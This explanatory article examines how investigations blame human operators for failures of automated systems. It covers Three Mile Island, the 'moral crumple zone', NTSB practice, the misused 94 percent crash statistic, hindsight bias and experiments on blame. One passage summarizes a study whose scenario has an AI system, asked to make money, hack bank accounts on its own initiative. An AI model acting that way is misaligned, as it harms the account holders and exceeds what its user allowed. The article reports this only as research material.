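# Blaming human operators in investigations of automated system failures

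## What it means to blame the nearest human

An automated system is a machine or software that does work a person could do. Most such systems still have an operator who controls or monitors them, such as a pilot, a reactor crew, the safety driver in a self-driving car, or an employee who approves an AI system's decisions. When one of these systems fails and hurts someone, people often say the operator made a mistake. Sometimes that is correct. In other cases, the operator had little information or control, and the designers, managers and regulators who had more of both get too little attention.

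### Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, is an early and well-documented case. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that sent water to the Unit 2 reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators carried heat away from the core, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure rose in the pipes around the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

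The people in the control room did not know this. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, their instruments showed the valve as closed. No gauge measured the water level in the vessel that held the core, because that vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff judged the level from another tank, the pressurizer, and took a high reading there to mean that water covered the core, which was wrong with the valve stuck open.

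The operators cut back the flow of emergency cooling water because it might fill the pressurizer completely, a condition that operators try to avoid. That decision looks baffling to anyone who already knows about the valve. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The core overheated and part of it melted. The radioactive releases were small, and the NRC reports no detectable health effects.

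The operators at Three Mile Island were quickly blamed for the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) cites a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline from two weeks later, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". After the NRC's investigators published their findings in August, headlines included NZPA-Reuter's *Human error main cause of accident at Three Mile Island* and Time's *Human error is to blame*. The investigators had concluded that the plant's equipment and emergency procedures were adequate to prevent the serious consequences if the operators had let them work. Time remarked that this would be some comfort to the people who design and build reactors.

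The investigators had reason to blame the operators, who cut off emergency cooling at several points and refused to believe instruments that showed the core getting dangerously hot. But late in its story, NZPA-Reuter reports that operators at other plants had reacted in much the same way during less serious accidents. The investigators attributed this to a "mind set" that crews must avoid overfilling the system "at almost any cost", and the NRC ordered operators across the country to retrain. If crews at several plants make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be something they have in common, and replacing one crew would not remove the danger.

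That October, a presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny reported that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. But the commission also called the underlying problems systemic, faulted the utility's management for tolerating poor practice in the control room, and made designing control rooms around human abilities one of its central recommendations. A shift supervisor testified that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. Someone had left the emergency feedwater valves shut after a test two days before the accident, and operators testified that a hanging tag hid the indicator light for one of them.

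Later summaries of the accident also rank the causes differently. The NRC now lists personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures side by side. The American Nuclear Society's *The TMI-2 Accident* gives inadequate instruments and training as root causes of the operators' failure to respond properly. Like most arguments over "human error", this one is about which cause to put first. Nobody in this group disputes the stuck valve or the decision to cut the water.

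### The moral crumple zone

Elish calls what happened to the Three Mile Island crew a moral crumple zone. She uses the term when people blame an automated system's failure on a human who had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish adds that this can happen "accidentally or intentionally".

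Elish insists that "moral crumple zone" means more than scapegoating, because the blame can follow from the way a system is set up. Her best example is the certification of autopilots. Under US guidance, a manufacturer must allow the pilot three seconds between recognizing a malfunction and starting to correct it, or one second during maneuvers and approach. An autopilot that leaves this margin counts as working correctly. Anything that goes wrong after the handover can then only count as the pilot's failure, because no certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. Elish uses this argument to interpret the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The guidance she cites is for small aircraft rather than airliners, so it illustrates her reasoning but gives less support to her interpretation of that crash.

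The idea grew out of earlier work on the law. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, looked at how US courts and regulators had handled autopilots since the 1950s. One might expect legal responsibility to have moved toward the makers of the automation as it took over more of the flying. They found that it mostly stayed with the pilot and, through the pilot, the airline. Federal rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, and courts have consistently upheld that. By Elish and Hwang's reading, the pilot answers for the flight whether the autopilot is on, off, misused or giving faulty information. (They also looked for studies behind the three-second and one-second allowances and knew of none.)

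In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in a jet's turbulent wake, and the plaintiff blamed air traffic controllers for bad instructions. The court blamed the pilot, partly for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that an airliner's crew had turned off the autopilot by accident because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer won. It had warned of the danger in the equipment manual, and the judge treated the warning as a kind of guard.

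Some rulings have gone against airlines and manufacturers. A California appeals court required American Airlines to show that it could not have prevented an autopilot malfunction that injured a passenger, and a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer Piper over an autopilot defect. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers. Part of the reason is that crashes destroy evidence. Regulations make the pilot answerable from the outset, while a plaintiff has to prove a defect, possibly from wreckage, so the pilot can end up with the blame even if no one is biased in favor of machines.

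### Who investigates, and for what purpose

The significance of a finding against an operator depends on who made it, because several inquiries with different purposes may follow a single accident.

Safety boards investigate accidents to prevent future ones. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation, rail, pipeline and marine accidents, as well as the road crashes it selects. The governing statute, available through govinfo, requires the board to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of an accident. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, the board does not investigate to determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". Congress has also barred litigants from using the board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, as AeroVerdict explains in an article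 on probable cause.

Under the National Transportation Safety Board's "party system," outside organizations supply technical experts during fact-finding (NTSB, 2024), so a manufacturer may help gather evidence about its own product. The board keeps out lawyers and insurers and does the analysis alone. Its members then vote on the probable cause.

Police and prosecutors want to know whether someone committed a crime. Under US law, a state's investigation of a road crash runs alongside the NTSB's, so the safety driver could face both after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Regulators decide whether anyone broke their rules and whether the rules need changing. They are in an awkward position when their own oversight was part of the problem. The NRC regulated Three Mile Island and then investigated the accident there. In the same week that its findings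 came out, a congressional committee rebuked it for failing to lead on emergency planning.

Civil courts decide who pays for an accident, while companies run their own inquiries with repairs, discipline and their legal position in mind. Blaming the operator is not always in a company's interest. Metropolitan Edison, the utility that employed the Three Mile Island crew, showed visitors a film attributing the accident to equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. This account was more balanced than the headlines, but it also suited the utility, because a finding of pure operator error would have blamed the utility as the employer and spared the company that built the reactor.

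A sentence like "the operator failed to monitor the system" can appear in any of these settings. A safety board uses it to describe a hazard that somebody should fix, while a prosecutor uses it to accuse the operator. Problems arise when readers take a statement made for one purpose as if it were made for the other.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

In a safety investigation, the "probable cause" is the board's formal statement of what caused the accident. It is unrelated to the "probable cause" that US police need for an arrest. A contributing factor is a condition that helped cause the accident but that the board ranks below the probable cause. In a review of 1999 accident data, the NTSB described how its investigators sort the evidence. Anything that helps explain the event is a "finding". Investigators may then label a finding as a cause, or as a factor, meaning a circumstance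 that contributed to the cause. One accident can have several of each.

The ranking matters because the probable cause is what people quote. Elish and Hwang give an example from 1934, when both engines of a Lockheed Electra failed shortly after takeoff. The Bureau of Air Commerce gave the probable cause as pilot error because the pilot had not tried the right fuel tank. The accident still counts as pilot error, although the Bureau also reported that the fuel gauge had not worked properly and that supervisors had put the plane into service without determining how much fuel it used.

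Practice may be changing. In January 2026 The Air Current, an aviation news service, observed that the NTSB's probable causes had often focused on the acts just before an accident, with institutional failures listed as contributing factors. It contrasted this with the board's finding on the Boeing 737 MAX 9 that lost a door plug in flight in January 2024, where the probable cause included Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, not just the four missing bolts. The Air Current reported that the probable cause also included weak surveillance by the Federal Aviation Administration, but Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* calls this a contributing factor. The board's own wording is worth checking because the two outlets disagree.

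### Limits of the concept

Elish based her argument on a few famous accidents, chosen because they show the pattern, and on early reports about self-driving cars. This evidence establishes that the pattern exists, but not how often investigators wrongly blame an operator, or whether they do so more often than they let a careless one off. Elish also wrote about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and left theories of legal liability aside. The court cases in her work with Hwang fill some of that gap, but only for aviation.

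Elish gives a counterexample to her own argument. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. A technician's rapid, mistaken keystrokes triggered the fault, but the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its maker. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software, and because the technician had no way of knowing anything was wrong except from patients' reports of pain. If she is right, operators are most likely to be wrongly blamed in the first days after a well-publicized accident in which they visibly had some chance to act.

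Nor does the concept clear operators in general. Elish writes that the actions of the Three Mile Island staff "without a doubt" led to the accident and made it worse. Her objection is to treating those actions in isolation. This leaves a practical difficulty, though. To call blame *misattributed*, one must already know how much control the operator had and what another competent person would have done with it, and the term supplies neither answer. An investigator has to work them out case by case. Culpability belongs late in that work, because a judgment made early tends to decide which evidence anyone bothers to collect. A workable order is:

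1. Do the statistics people cite about human error measure causes at all?
2. Is knowledge of the outcome distorting the way people judge the operator's decisions?
3. Does the evidence support what the manufacturer said in the days after the accident?
4. What did the operator know at each moment, and what would the situation have looked like from that seat?
5. Did the displays and controls make clear what the automation was doing?
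6. What did the designers assume a person would notice and do, and did they test it?
7. If the job was to watch the system, could an ordinary person have kept watching well enough?
8. If the job was to approve the system's decisions, did the reviewer have the time, information and authority to refuse?
9. If the operator broke a rule, did colleagues routinely break it too, and why?
10. Given all of that, was the operator culpable, and by what standard?
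11. How should the investigator word the findings and recommendations so that somebody fixes the hazard?

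## Checking the claim that human error causes most accidents

Arguments about who caused an accident often start from a percentage. The best-known one in the United States is that 94 percent of car crashes are due to human error, but the research behind that figure measured something narrower than the causes of crashes. If it had measured causes, an investigator who blamed the driver would nearly always be right, and the rest of the inquiry would be a formality.

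### Where the 94 percent comes from

The figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a two-page statistical note from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. The note summarizes a survey in which researchers went to the scenes of 5,470 crashes between July 3, 2005 and December 31, 2007. They weighted these to represent about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. NHTSA's earlier report to Congress, *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), lists the conditions for including a crash. Among other things, the crash had to happen between 6 a.m. and midnight, emergency medical services had to respond, and at least one car or other light vehicle had to need towing.

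For each crash, the researchers identified the event that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the lane line. Then they chose the immediate reason for that event, called the "critical reason", which is often the last failure in the chain leading to the crash. They normally chose only one per crash, and assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the environment in 2 percent. In the remaining 2 percent, the reason was unknown.

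NHTSA also divided up the drivers' share:

| Type of driver error | Share of driver-assigned crashes |
|---|---|
| Recognition (inattention, distraction, failing to look) | 41% |
| Decision (driving too fast for conditions, misjudging a gap) | 33% |
| Performance (overcorrecting, poor steering) | 11% |
| Non-performance (falling asleep, for example) | 7% |
| Other | 8% |

In the same note, NHTSA warned readers not to treat a critical reason as the cause of a crash or as a finding of fault.

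Two cases in the 2008 report show why the warning matters. In the first, the driver of a pickup truck accelerated to pass a minivan on a wet, curving highway, felt the rear end slip and hit a concrete barrier. The truck's rear tires were nearly bald, with 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers listed the tires as an associated factor but gave the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions, so this crash is part of the 94 percent. In the second, a driver went straight past a stop sign that was completely hidden by leaves and branches, and hit another car. The researchers assigned the critical reason to the road.

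Both decisions are defensible, but they are judgments, and NHTSA concedes that choosing a single reason per crash "can be subjective in nature". Choosing one reason also leaves out other problems that the researchers recorded. They found tire or wheel deficiencies on 526 vehicles in the sample but made tires or wheels the critical reason in only 56 crashes. They recorded wet surfaces, blocked views and other road problems for 1,629 vehicles but made the road the critical reason in 94 crashes. They did not judge whether each of these conditions had contributed, so the larger numbers are not counts of causes. Vehicle faults were probably less likely to be found, because the researchers mostly looked at the outside of the vehicles and made no detailed inspections.

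### Older figures and their counting rules

The belief that people cause about nine accidents in ten is much older than the survey. In *Industrial Accident Prevention*, first published in 1931, H. W. Heinrich attributed 88 percent of workplace accidents to unsafe acts, 10 percent to unsafe physical conditions and 2 percent to causes nobody could prevent. He drew on 12,000 insurance claims and 63,000 records from plant owners. Manuele (2011) reports in *Reviewing Heinrich* that attempts to locate the original research failed. Even the people who revised the book for a later edition had only the earlier editions to work from.

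Heinrich attributed 88 percent of accidents to people's unsafe acts and 10 percent to mechanical conditions. He assigned each one to a single cause, and "in no case were both personal and mechanical causes charged". If a careless worker lost a finger in an unguarded machine, Heinrich had to pick one. In Pennsylvania's statistics for 1953, which Manuele cites, an accident could be counted under both causes. Among 91,773 reported cases, hazardous conditions played a part in 92 percent of the nonfatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 percent.

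Manuele prefers a rule associated with the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, that 85 percent of problems lie in the system and 15 percent with the worker. Manuele says he reached a similar conclusion from reading more than 1,700 incident reports, but he also found that about 80 percent of them had inadequate information about causes. Poor data is as much a reason to doubt Deming's 85 percent as Heinrich's 88 percent.

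For the most careful of the older studies, *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (1979), Treat, Tumbas and colleagues sent technicians to 2,258 crashes in Monroe County, Indiana, in the 1970s and had a team of specialists examine 420 of them in depth. They called something a cause if the crash would not have happened without it, and they set no limit on the number of causes per crash. The specialists found a definite or probable human cause in 92.6 percent of crashes, an environmental one in 33.8 percent and a vehicle one in 12.6 percent. These add up to 139 percent because many crashes had causes of more than one kind.

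This rule still requires someone to decide what counts as normal. Treat and colleagues compared each crash with an alert, sober, defensive driver in a car that met its manufacturing standards, on a clear, dry road. They called this baseline "somewhat arbitrary" and wrote that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if they had assumed that a normal car has radar-triggered anti-lock brakes. The driver who failed to notice the traffic slowing would have been just as inattentive, but the car would also have counted as defective.

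David Shinar, who co-wrote the study, later complained that it "gets cited a lot for the wrong reason". In *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, the human factors writer Marc Green quotes him as explaining that the study identified behavior that, had it been different, would have prevented the accident, but never claimed that this behavior was *the* cause. The misreading is partly understandable, because the report uses the word "cause" throughout.

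The usual figure for aviation is 70 to 80 percent. It is hard to check because people tend to quote it without citing a study or defining "human error", which might mean errors by pilots alone or also those by mechanics and air traffic controllers. The NTSB also distinguishes between causes and factors, so a count of accidents in which pilot error was a cause will be lower than one that also includes accidents in which it was a factor. Readers need to know what was counted before they can usefully compare this figure with the 94 percent for cars.

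### The same 100 crashes, counted three ways

An invented example makes the effect of the rule easier to see. Suppose investigators know everything about 100 crashes:

- In 40, the driver made a mistake and nothing else was wrong.
- In 34, the driver made a mistake on a badly designed or badly maintained stretch of road.
- In 20, the driver made a mistake in a car with worn tires or brakes.
- In 3, a part of the car failed without warning and the driver did nothing wrong.
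- In 3, the road was the only problem, as with the hidden stop sign.

Assume that whenever a driver made a mistake, it came last.

| Counting rule | Driver | Road | Vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last event before the crash | 94 | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Every factor present | 94 | 37 | 23 | 154 |
| Earliest thing wrong | 40 | 37 | 23 | 100 |

The last-event rule leaves out most of the road and car problems. Sixty of the crashes involved a bad road or a faulty car, but the first row shows only six. The rule adds no driver errors, since the driver's number is the same in the first two rows.

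The third row also allows only one cause per crash, but it uses the earliest problem, because the bad road and the worn tires were there before the driver's mistake. The driver's share falls from 94 to 40, although the drivers' behavior is the same. The rules suit different purposes. Someone designing a device that acts in the last two seconds before a collision might want the first row, but a highway department deciding which roads to repair would learn little from it.

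### How a critical reason became a cause

Some people at NHTSA understood the distinction. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that several NHTSA officials said they deliberately avoided mentioning causation when they discussed the survey.

Others were less careful. In July 2017 NHTSA's Jack Danielson told a congressional committee that "over 90 percent of serious crashes are due to human choice and error", according to the transport news site Streetsblog. On its web page about automated vehicles, quoted by Vice, NHTSA called the 94 percent figure a "critical and tragic fact" on which the vehicles' potential to save lives rested. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Final Rule Modifying FMVSS for AVs* reports that James Owens of NHTSA used "more than 90 percent" to defend a rule that adapted safety standards for vehicles without manual controls.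 The word "serious" is also questionable, because nearly half of the drivers in the survey had no injury.

TTNews' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, an Associated Press story, reports that state transportation agencies repeated the claim, often while promoting automated vehicles. One state agency defended the research to Streetsblog as giving the "best estimated cause of crashes in our country". A Maine resident cited the figures in testimony to the state legislature, arguing that no data showed vehicle safety inspections made roads safer. The survey was poor evidence for that because its researchers had not inspected the vehicles in any detail.

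The most prominent objection came from Jennifer Homendy, chair of the NTSB. In January 2022 she told the Associated Press that the statistic was misleading and dangerous, and that it "relieves everybody else of responsibility they have for improving safety", including the Department of Transportation. Later that month, in the Streetsblog interview *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), she listed the people it relieved of responsibility: planners, designers, engineers and regulators. She also said that self-driving car developers had taken the number from NHTSA's page and used it to argue that their cars would fix the problem, though she named no company.

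Streetsblog reports that NHTSA removed the figure from its materials within days. Green finds Homendy's criticism ironic because he thinks the NTSB has the same habit. He cites a 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations, which found that the board had attributed the accident to a human in 26 of them. His challenge to the board is fair, but it doesn't make the 94 percent figure more accurate.

People kept citing the claim after it was removed from the website. Green wrote his article, which cites work from 2024, in response to what he saw as a growing number of citations. It is unclear how much officials and companies still relied on the figure in 2025 and 2026.

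### What the figure is good for

Drivers do matter. When the Indiana specialists counted only the causes they were certain of, they found a human cause in 70.7 percent of crashes, an environmental cause in 12.4 percent and a vehicle cause in 4.5 percent. They could list any number of causes for each crash, so the gap does not come from having to choose one. Green accepts that drivers cause many accidents, perhaps most. Homendy also says that individuals have a responsibility to make safe decisions. Smith considers the 90 percent claim a good starting point for discussing automated driving but a bad conclusion, partly because automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer.

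Knowing what would have prevented a crash is useful even if it does not settle who or what caused it. NHTSA ran its survey largely to help engineers develop crash-avoidance technology. In about 11 percent of the crashes, the vehicle with the critical reason had crossed a lane line, a figure that helps makers of lane departure warnings estimate how many crashes their products might address. A change to the machine can also remedy a human error, and Treat and colleagues suggested radar-activated brakes for inattention. But they cautioned that removing a cause might prevent fewer crashes than they had attributed to it, because investigators who know that a crash happened tend to overestimate how avoidable it was.

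The 94 percent figure was always a weak argument for self-driving cars because it doesn't measure the mistakes a computer would make in the driver's place. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The comparison applies only to the driverless cars studied, and the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. It is still much better evidence than a count of the last mistakes human drivers made before crashing.

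### Operators whose job is to step in last

A last-event rule is particularly misleading when a person's job is to back up a machine. Manuele describes a plant operation that produced a highly toxic gas with no color or smell. The automatic detection and alarm system had been deteriorating for years. Management cut the maintenance staff by a third and decided not to replace the system. A new procedure required employees to test for gas before entering the area, but supervisors let them skip the test. Eventually the detectors and the alarm both failed, and an employee who went in without testing died. Under a last-event rule, the cause of the accident would be the employee's failure to test.

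The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia criticized investigations that "blame a failure only on the last step in a complex process". As Manuele quotes it, the board added that the usual response is to fix the technical fault, replace or retrain the individual, and believe the problem is solved.

When an operator supervises an automated system, the operator's mistake comes last by design, because it is a failure to correct something the automation has already done wrong. If the operator does correct it, there is usually no accident to record. Suppose that an automated system fails 1,000 times, its operators correct 990 of the failures, and the other ten lead to accidents. In each accident, the last event is an operator failing to step in, so all ten would be counted as human error in the statistics, even though the operators prevented 99 percent of the possible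 accidents.

Now suppose the manufacturer releases worse software, which fails 2,000 times, and the operators again catch 99 percent of the failures. There are 20 accidents instead of ten, but the share due to human error is still 100 percent. It would also be 100 percent if the software had improved. Under the rule, investigators would attribute an accident to the machine only if they decided the operator had no real chance to prevent the harm, as they did for the driver at the hidden stop sign. To decide this, they need to know what the operator could see and do at the time.

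## Why people judging an accident settle on the operator

People judging an accident already know the outcome when they ask what the operator could have seen and done. Psychologists have measured how that knowledge changes people's judgments. They have also tested experimentally how people divide blame between a human and a machine, with more mixed results than the idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest.

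### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave groups of 80 to 100 students at Israeli universities short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes for each. Some students read only the description. Others also read a final sentence saying which outcome had happened, though for most of them this sentence was false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

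Students who did not know how the war between the British and the Gurkhas ended gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory on average, and students who read that the British had won gave them 57 percent. The Gurkhas' chances also rose, from 21 percent to 38 percent, among students who wrongly believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons, and in every one, students who were told an outcome rated it likelier than students who were not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

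The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated this as highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it much lower. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a valve stuck open can see every reading that pointed to the valve as a clear warning, although the crew saw it among dozens of other alarms.

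Fischhoff conceded that some of this adjustment could be reasonable, since the fact that something happened is some evidence, though weak, that it was likely. But people don't notice themselves adjusting. When he asked another 80 students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalog of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, with a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. In one of these, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), 431 Brazilians showed no significant difference between hindsight and foresight, though pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined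 122 studies and found a small average effect (a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations) that varied with how familiar people were with the task. Part of the effect sometimes reverses. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated events as less foreseeable afterwards, while misremembering their own predictions as closer to what had happened. So hindsight bias is probably real on average, but nobody can assume that a particular investigator has it, or know how strong it is.

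Outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it turned out badly, has held up better. Baron and Hershey first showed it in 1988 with 20 undergraduates, who rated 15 medical decisions that differed only in who decided and whether things went well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. In it, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and probably add five years to his life, but 8 percent of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, even though the physician had known the same things in both cases. The bias also appeared among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count.

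Two of their other results matter for accident investigations. Participants held the physician slightly less responsible after a failure, so outcome bias concerns how good a decision seems, not who is responsible for it. After a failure, they also thought it a little less likely that most people would have chosen the operation. Investigators often judge an operator's conduct by asking whether a comparable person would have done the same, and their answer may depend on the outcome.

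Neither bias is specific to operators. An engineer's decision to fit one sensor instead of two also looks worse after a crash, if someone examines it. Explaining why people examine the operator's decision first requires experiments in which a human and a machine both contributed to the harm.

### When the human and the machine both fail

The best-known of these experiments are in Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to correct the main one, and either could be human or machine. In some stories, the car was on a safe course and only the backup made a mistake, by steering it into the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at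 fault. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, and it made no reliable difference whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, the human came off worse in all five studies, but by very different amounts:

| Study | What participants read | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
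|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short scenarios | 786 | 16.9 points |
| 2 | Short scenarios | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3 | Dilemmas (hit one pedestrian or five) | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4 | Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper articles, representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

People who cite this work usually mention only the direction of the effect. In the largest and most representative sample, the gap was 2.6 points, with both drivers scoring in the high 60s. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might be too lenient with carmakers, a concern that the first two studies support much better than the last.

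In Study 1, participants rated a machine's blame at 68 when it shared the car with another machine, and at 57 when it was the main driver with a human as its backup. The machine made the same mistake in both cases, so adding a human who was supposed to be watching made it look less blameworthy. Being the last to act had no consistent effect, so participants were not just applying the last-event rule that produced the 94 percent figure for road crashes.

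Perhaps people blame the human because they overestimate what a human can do in a few seconds. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 250 people. In its stories, a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time suddenly asked the driver to take over, the driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Depending on the story, the driver had been paying attention, looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming for a shorter or longer time.

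Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take control, but this made no significant difference to the blame they assigned. They blamed a driver whose mind had wandered about as much as one who had chosen to do something else. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car's blame about 65 points below the driver's and the manufacturer's about 56 points below the driver's.

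Beckers and colleagues concluded that people blame drivers for crashes they cannot reasonably avoid. That is too generous to the driver who spent several minutes reading the news, because that driver chose to be unprepared. It fits the daydreamer better, and also the attentive driver, whom participants blamed only about 10 points less than the distracted drivers. With 50 people per story, the study could also have missed a modest effect of ability on blame.

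Some people are blamed for accidents even though they had no controls. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属* (roughly, "Responsibility for accidents involving fully automated vehicles") reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants from China and South Korea. The participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than the passenger of an ordinary taxi, though the occupants of the driverless cars could not have steered or braked.

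A bad outcome may also lead people to assign more responsibility to the human in particular. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judged a driver and an AI assistant that was actively helping. They rated the two about equally responsible when the trip ended safely, but the driver considerably more responsible when the car crashed.

### Operators who blame themselves

The pattern extends beyond cars. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member team processing bank loans. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and it was unclear which member had caused it. Participants rated a human 7 to 14 points more responsible (out of 100) when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when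 they imagined themselves as the human. The researchers think people see an AI as having little freedom to act otherwise, so they assign the responsibility to the teammate who has some. The studies were not preregistered, and every story was about bank loans, so the effect needs testing in other settings.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured how responsible people feel while supervising a machine. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a support system let participants choose from all six, or only four, two or one. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

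Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than the rest, but those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. No option could have prevented the final crash, though the participants had no way of knowing that. The support system improved accuracy only when it left them a single action.

Operators often say after an accident that it was their fault. These two studies suggest that such statements are weak evidence of fault. A person can feel responsible because there was a button to press, whether or not pressing it would have helped. Investigators may still be tempted to treat the statements as confessions.

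### Experiments in which people blame the machine more

Other researchers have found the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in easier and harder situations. Participants took the difficulty into account for both but still blamed the automated cars more. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* describes work by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues on crashes of partly automated cars. When the automation caused the crash, participants blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than they blamed a human driver for an equivalent crash. They also wanted more compensation for the victim. Meier, Wylie and Laham, however, found no difference in the first two studies of *Who's to Blame*. Participants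 blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine.

Much of the conflict probably comes from what the researchers compared. Franklin and Liu compared separate crashes, one with a machine at fault and one with a human at fault. Awad and Beckers asked participants to judge a human and a machine involved in the same crash. Both sets of results can be right if people blame a machine harshly when it fails alone but less when a human can share the blame. Awad's second study supports this, with a machine scoring 76 for blame when it was the car's only driver and 60 when it had a human backup.

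The human's assigned job also affects blame. In the experiments by Awad and Beckers, the human often had a duty to watch and correct the machine. In Meier's, the human and the machine acted independently, so neither had failed to supervise the other.

People also care about who made the harmful choice. In Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money, and the system hacked into bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the AI had come up with the hacking by itself, it got 74 and the user 50. In a version with the roles swapped, an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the banks. The human got about 94 points and the AI about 26. Participants therefore gave a human who had only asked for money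 about twice as much blame as an AI that had done the same.

Finally, the result depends on whom participants are allowed to blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, gave 199 American mock jurors cases in which generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36 percent of them gave the AI a share. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and had to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 percent of the relevant cases, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim instead of the company. That range is too wide to show how big the effect is, but real courts impose the same restriction, because nobody can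 sue or prosecute software.

Whether people blame the operator depends on the situation, not simply on a preference for blaming humans. An operator is most exposed to blame when the machine made the first mistake, the operator had a duty to catch it, and there is no obvious way to hold the machine to account, as is the case with many automated systems.

### Where investigators stop

In nearly all of these experiments, members of the public read short invented stories. Professional investigators have training, months of time and physical evidence, but they can still blame the operator, for reasons that have more to do with their methods.

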